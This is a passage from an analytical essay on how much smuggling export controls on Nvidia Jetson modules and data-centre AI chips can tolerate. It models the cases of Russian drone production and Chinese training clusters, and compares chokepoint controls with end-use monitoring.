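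The loss of privacy follows the same pattern. A data-centre owner that reports its chips' locations reveals commercial information to its supplier and possibly to the US government, mainly how much computing capacity it has and where. This is unwelcome, especially to a company in a country that distrusts Washington, but a business can negotiate terms. Single-unit registration would put the names and addresses of millions of students, hobbyists and small firms in a database that hackers or other governments could target. Location reporting would go further, because a module inside a household robot would report where its owner lives.

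## How much leakage can a control tolerate before it stops working?

Officials cannot visit four million small buyers, so a control on a mass-market product will always leak. Whether a 1% leak defeats the control depends on how much the forbidden user needs compared with global sales.

### A simple model

Suppose a forbidden user needs N units a year and manufacturers sell S units worldwide. If smugglers divert a share d of those sales, the user receives d × S units. The control keeps the user short only while

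d < N ÷ S

The leakage rate here is the share of world sales that is diverted. A user who needs 10,000 units of a product can get them from 1% of a year's sales if a million are sold annually, but would need half of the year's sales if only 20,000 are sold.

Most users also have other sources, such as domestic factories, foreign makers outside the control and old stock. If these supply P units a year, the user needs only the remainder from smugglers:

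d < (N − P) ÷ S

Once P reaches N, the control fails even if nothing leaks.

A shortage can reduce production without stopping it. For example, a drone factory that gets half the computers it needs can still equip half its drones. A low and steady leakage rate may mean that enforcement works, or that buyers already have enough, since smugglers have no reason to bring in more than their customers want.

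### A drone programme

Ukraine's military intelligence service estimates that Russia makes about 10,000 strike, decoy and reconnaissance drones a month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). About 2,000 of them are ordinary Geran-2s. The service had earlier said that Russia planned to make 11,000 strike drones in August, RBC-Ukraine reported. Estimates for the jet-powered models range from 2,000 a month in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* to 4,000 in the intelligence service's October figures.

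The public evidence doesn't show how many of these drones carry an AI module. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) found nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 components in Ukraine's database, across six types of drone and one cruise missile. The entries record types of parts, not quantities. The calculation below therefore assumes three levels of need, from one Geran-2 in ten to every drone at the rate planned for August.

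World sales are just as uncertain, because Nvidia does not publish unit sales for its Jetson modules. It reports $25.2 billion of "Edge Computing" revenue for its latest four quarters, but that line also includes PCs, game consoles, workstations and cars, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If Jetsons bring in 1% to 10% of that revenue at an average of $500 each, Nvidia sells between 500,000 and 5 million a year. A 4% share gives 2 million. Both the shares and the average price are assumptions.

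The table shows the share of world sales that would have to leak before Russia had all the modules it needed, if it had no other source.

| Modules needed a year | 500,000 sold | 2 million sold | 5 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (one Geran-2 in ten) | 0.5% | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| 24,000 (every Geran-2) | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 132,000 (every drone, at August's planned rate) | 26% | 6.6% | 2.6% |

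In the middle case, Nvidia and its distributors would have to keep almost 99% of all modules out of Russian hands before even one drone had to go without a module.

Customs records offer a rough check. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle found at least $108 million of Nvidia products had reached Russia since the invasion. That total covers all Nvidia products, including graphics cards. If a tenth of the value was Jetsons at $500 each, Russia received about 21,600 of them, or fewer than 5,000 a year. That would be enough for one in ten Geran-2 drones, but not for all of them.

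The true tolerance is probably lower than the table suggests, because P is large. Chinese chips can run small vision models, and lawful users also see alternatives. After Nvidia raised its prices in July 2026, a robot developer started a forum thread, *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, asking what others were using and listing boards from AMD, Intel, Raspberry Pi, Qualcomm and Rockchip as options.

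A much more ambitious programme would be easier to hinder. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024, most of them small. If Russia wanted a Jetson in half of them, it would need 750,000 a year, more than a third of sales in the middle case. No smuggling network could hide purchases on that scale. Russia would have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and the control would work only if they could not make enough.

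### A training cluster

For data-centre AI chips, N depends on how large a cluster the forbidden user wants. The smallest size considered here is 100,000 H100s. The middle one is 100,000 chips of the average type Nvidia is making in 2026, equivalent to about 390,000 H100s. The largest is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the total that Epoch AI estimates the American company xAI had at the end of 2025. By coincidence, this is also Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China by then.

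On the sales side, Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI also counts 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. A year of TPU shipments at that rate would bring the combined total to 31 million. Nvidia's output alone is the better figure for S, because Google uses or rents out most of its TPUs, so smugglers have little chance to buy them.

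| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output only (23 million) | Including TPUs (31 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 390,000 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 660,000 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

These percentages are close to those for drones. By this measure the chip control has already failed for the two smaller clusters. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. The same amount in 2026 would be 2.1% of Nvidia's output.

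But the model so far treats chips in a hundred different buildings as if they were in one. A leaked module equips one drone wherever it ends up, while a training cluster needs its chips together. If the largest single buyer manages to gather a share g of all diverted chips, the condition becomes

d < N ÷ (g × S)

If smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, a buyer would need to gather about 21% of them to build the cluster of 100,000 within a year. A buyer who gathered 10% would get 48,000.

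There is evidence for both high and low values of g. CNAS (2025) found that Chinese listings for servers with controlled chips claimed an average stock of around 1,200 chips, so a buyer would have to buy the entire stock of more than 80 such dealers to collect 100,000. However, the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's inspectors did not find at Megaspeed were worth about 111,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for the smallest cluster if the chips went to a single customer in China, but nobody has shown that they went to China or to one customer.

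After gathering the chips, the buyer must connect thousands of servers with fast network equipment and supply at least 70 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Owning the chips is legal in China, so running a large site there puts nobody at legal risk. The chips are easiest to spot earlier, when a little-known company in Malaysia or Thailand orders tens of thousands of them.

Keeping the cluster running may be harder. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Meta could return faulty parts to its suppliers, but the owner of smuggled chips has to buy spares from smugglers or set aside part of the cluster for spare parts.

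These obstacles hinder training much more than use. One eight-chip server can run a large language model by itself, so a single leaked server is useful for inference, just as a single leaked Jetson is useful in a drone. China also obtained many inference chips lawfully, including about 1.5 million H20s by ChinaTalk's estimate. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but may serve models better than the H100.

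The computing power needed also changes differently over time for drones and for training. A drone needs about the same computing power to recognise a truck each year while module sales grow, so the tolerable leakage rate falls every year. A company that wants to keep up in training needs a bigger cluster each time its rivals build one. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would fill the 660,000 cluster on paper, but a rival aiming for the world's largest cluster would still be far from reaching it.

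### Smuggling as a tax

A control that leaks still makes the product more expensive. In July 2026 Nvidia raised the price of its $249 Jetson kit to $399, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. If smugglers charge three times the normal price, they add about $500 to the cost of a drone that uses the kit at the old price, and about $800 at the new one.

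Ukraine's president says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Putting a smuggled module into every jet-powered drone, at 4,000 drones a month, would add about $38 million, or 0.3%, to that budget.

Smugglers' mark-ups are a serious expense for a training cluster. A hundred thousand chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion. Epoch AI puts smugglers' prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, which adds $1.5 billion to $3 billion. A company with a budget of $3 billion would get about 67,000 chips at the lower mark-up and 50,000 at the higher one.

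The tax reduces the number of chips bought because they are most of what the buyer is paying for. Suppose a long-range drone costs $50,000 and tripling the price of its AI module adds $800. The drone's price rises by only 1.6%. The same $800 would add 80% to the price of a $1,000 drone, so a high price could keep AI modules out of cheap front-line drones even when many leak. However, Jackson notes that The New York Times has reported Nvidia hardware in Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone. Its makers apparently thought the module was worth the money or paid much less than the tripled price.

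The smuggling premium of $1.5 billion to $3 billion goes to the smugglers, not to a government as a tax would, and they can spend some of it on new front companies and false paperwork.

### Comparing the two strategies

In the condition d < (N − P) ÷ S, end-use monitoring lowers d, the share that leaks. Control at a chokepoint also lowers d but, unlike monitoring, it can keep P small too. Restricting lithography machines and memory stops Huawei from making enough chips to replace the ones Nvidia is barred from selling. If China's factories could replace those chips, even perfect monitoring of Nvidia's customers would achieve little.

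The table compares the strategies on leakage and four other points, using the cases from AI chips, Russia and China.

| | Control at a chokepoint | End-use monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | No known leak of a complete extreme ultraviolet machine; large leaks of older machines, memory and dies | Can be low for large orders; hardly reduced for single modules |
| Cost to lawful trade | High for a few firms, such as the $9 billion of ASML sales at risk | Pennies a unit on bulk orders; about $20 on a single kit |
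| Dependence on allies | Needs every producing country | Needs every country the goods pass through |
| Incentive to substitute | Strong, because the rival loses its supplier | Weaker, because civilian buyers keep theirs |
| Risk of retaliation | Higher | Lower, but foreign governments can refuse inspections |

Monitoring's dependence on allies is an underrated problem. TechSpot reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia over five months in 2024. Records showed H100s in 998 of them, or about 8,000 chips at eight per server. The servers were worth around $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total for Nvidia products, which presumably left them out because customs forms describe such machines as Dell servers. The exports were legal under India's trade rules, so an Indian inspector who knew everything about the buyer would still have had no Indian law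 to apply. A chokepoint control needs cooperation from fewer governments, but it needs every one of those, as the delays by Japan and the Netherlands showed.

Substitution limits how long a strategy lasts. In the middle drone case, 24,000 modules from sales of 2 million give a tolerance of 1.2%. If a ban on all sales to China led Chinese companies to increase their supply of suitable modules to Russia by 6,000 each year, the tolerance would fall to 0.9%, then 0.6%, then 0.3%, and reach zero in the fourth year. The numbers are invented, but a control that creates competitors does have to leak less every year to have the same effect. Monitoring creates fewer competitors because Chinese robot makers can keep buying from Nvidia.

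Retaliation is harder to attribute to chip controls. China's magnet licences followed American tariffs, and its stricter review of drone exports followed the ban on new foreign robots, so neither was a direct response to a chip control. Both show that China will use its own chokepoints in a trade dispute. Some of the cost falls on companies outside the chip industry, such as carmakers. But China did not cut off any supplies when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20.

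### Who prefers which, and why

The case for chokepoints comes mostly from people who work on national security. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that scale is an advantage in developing leading AI and that China can't produce enough chips to compete. Feith writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Feith also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

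Those figures support the claim that P is small, since they imply that Huawei makes 0.9% to 2.3% as much as the United States. Epoch AI's separate estimate is also below 4% of Nvidia's output. None of this shows how much computing power Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk counts more than 460,000 H100-equivalents of lawful foreign purchases, and Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent others abroad. Feith's argument about scale also applies only to the newest and largest models. Nvidia (2026) quotes its vice president for robotics, Deepu Talla, who was promoting a small computer, as saying that small and medium models have reached the accuracy of last year's largest. If he is even roughly right, denying chips delays a capability by a year or two, until cheap hardware can provide it.

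In a report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist argue for stronger enforcement of the chip rules because large numbers of chips already escape them. Some of the smuggling they describe is crude, with sellers relabelling shipments as tea or toys. This supports spending more on inspections, because an officer who opens the box will find the chips. But smugglers use crude methods only while these work, so the first extra inspectors would probably catch more than later ones.

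Chipmakers object to both strategies when they reduce sales, although Nvidia has accepted some monitoring that it designs and runs itself. Jensen Huang told senators the supply chain was too complicated to track, according to The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026).

The argument about complexity is sound for Jetsons but much weaker for data-centre chips. A company doesn't have to follow every chip to notice that a small firm in Bangkok has ordered tens of thousands of them.

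Nvidia told TechSpot in 2025 that it would cut off any Jetson distributor it found violating US export controls. Yle's findings suggest that this would have little effect, because another company can replace one that is cut off after a single sale. More than 300 companies had sold Nvidia products to Russia, and most appeared in the records only once. Nearly 80 of the sellers were on American or EU sanctions lists.

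Economists who study the Russian controls tend to judge them by prices and quantities rather than by whether any parts get through. The KSE researchers propose a wider foreign-direct product rule and fines for careless manufacturers. These measures would lower d, but China, which is outside the coalition, would keep P high, so they would mostly raise prices. This fits Simola's view that sanctions can't replace aid to Ukraine.

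The security case is strongest for machines and memory, where China has few substitutes and its smugglers have few sellers to approach. CNAS is right about bulk orders of finished chips. Neither argument applies to the cheapest modules, where Nvidia's objection deserves more weight than its commercial interest might suggest.

### A speed limit for modules and a weight limit for robots

A threshold changes the tolerable leakage rate by changing which sales count in S. Assume, for illustration, that Nvidia sells 50,000 of its fastest module, the T5000, each year, and that a blacklisted Chinese robot maker needs 5,000. A control on the T5000 alone could tolerate 10% leakage, far more than a control that also covered millions of cheap modules. The T5000 now costs $4,999 in large orders, so sellers could also afford to check each buyer.

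A speed limit at the bottom of the range is complicated by software updates, which can make a device faster after it is sold. Nvidia raised the speed of its entry-level kit from 40 to 67 trillion operations a second with a software update. On the US measure, that raised the total processing performance of kits people already owned from 160 to 268. If the limit had been 200, the download could have turned a lawfully sold kit into a controlled product. Officials would need a rule for software as well, like the one BIS wrote for thermal cameras.

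Advertised speed is also a poor guide to usefulness. Nvidia says its upcoming entry-level computer, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, runs models twice as fast as the current kit. Its advertised speed is only 16% higher, at 78 trillion operations a second. Much of the gain comes from faster memory and better processing cores. A threshold set between the two advertised speeds would seem to separate similar products, and one set above both would miss the doubling in performance.

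A weight limit is much easier to enforce. A customs officer can put a robot on a scale, and a software update can't make it heavier later. China's limit of 80 kilograms with battery and load also keeps S small. If companies ship four-legged robots all year at the rate of the first half of 2026, they will sell about 70,000, and an army that wants 200 needs only 0.3% of them. Assuming a fifth of the 28,000 industrial ones weigh more than the limit, controlled sales are 5,600, and 200 robots are 3.6% of that.

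A robot's weight is a reasonable indicator of how much it can carry, but not of how well it can scout. A manufacturer can also redesign an 82-kilogram robot to weigh 79. The weight limit might therefore keep an army from buying a few hundred machines for moving heavy loads but still let it buy thousands for reconnaissance.

### Delay, information and limits on use

When a control can't deny supply, it may still delay it. For a cluster, the delay follows from the model:

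years needed = N ÷ (g × d × S)

With 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled each year, a buyer who gets a tenth of them needs about two years to collect a cluster of 100,000. If enforcement halves the smuggling, the buyer needs about four. By then the chips are old and the cluster is small compared with rival clusters. The same delay does less harm to a drone programme, because each module is useful as soon as it arrives and the factory can stockpile cheap modules in advance.

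Controls also produce information. Investigators dated the Jetson Orin in Russia's S-71M cruise missile to March 2025, which proves that supply continued three years after the invasion. Yle's list of sellers gives officials names to investigate. Gathering information can conflict with denying supply, because an intelligence service may learn more by watching a smuggling route than by closing it. Investigators could also lose a source if a control worked too well. If Russian designers replaced Jetsons with Chinese chips, Ukraine would have to ask Chinese manufacturers where each part was sold, and they have little reason to answer.

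Governments could also limit use instead of supply. Since 2014, countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention in Geneva, and the UN secretary-general has called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. A ban on weapons that choose their own human targets would apply whatever chip they contained, and it would not burden students who buy Jetsons. But Russia voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Inspectors also could not easily verify compliance, because a weapon that follows a target and one that chooses its own may differ by only a few lines of software.

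Limits on use are more practical for large-scale computing, because a provider that rents out chips keeps control of them. A company in Malaysia can close a customer's account on the day it learns who the customer is, whereas nobody can take back an H100 that has reached Shenzhen. The American rule of November 2026 on training advanced models depends on that control. Training ties up thousands of linked chips for weeks, which the provider can see without reading the customer's data, but someone who rents a single server to run a finished model looks like any other customer.
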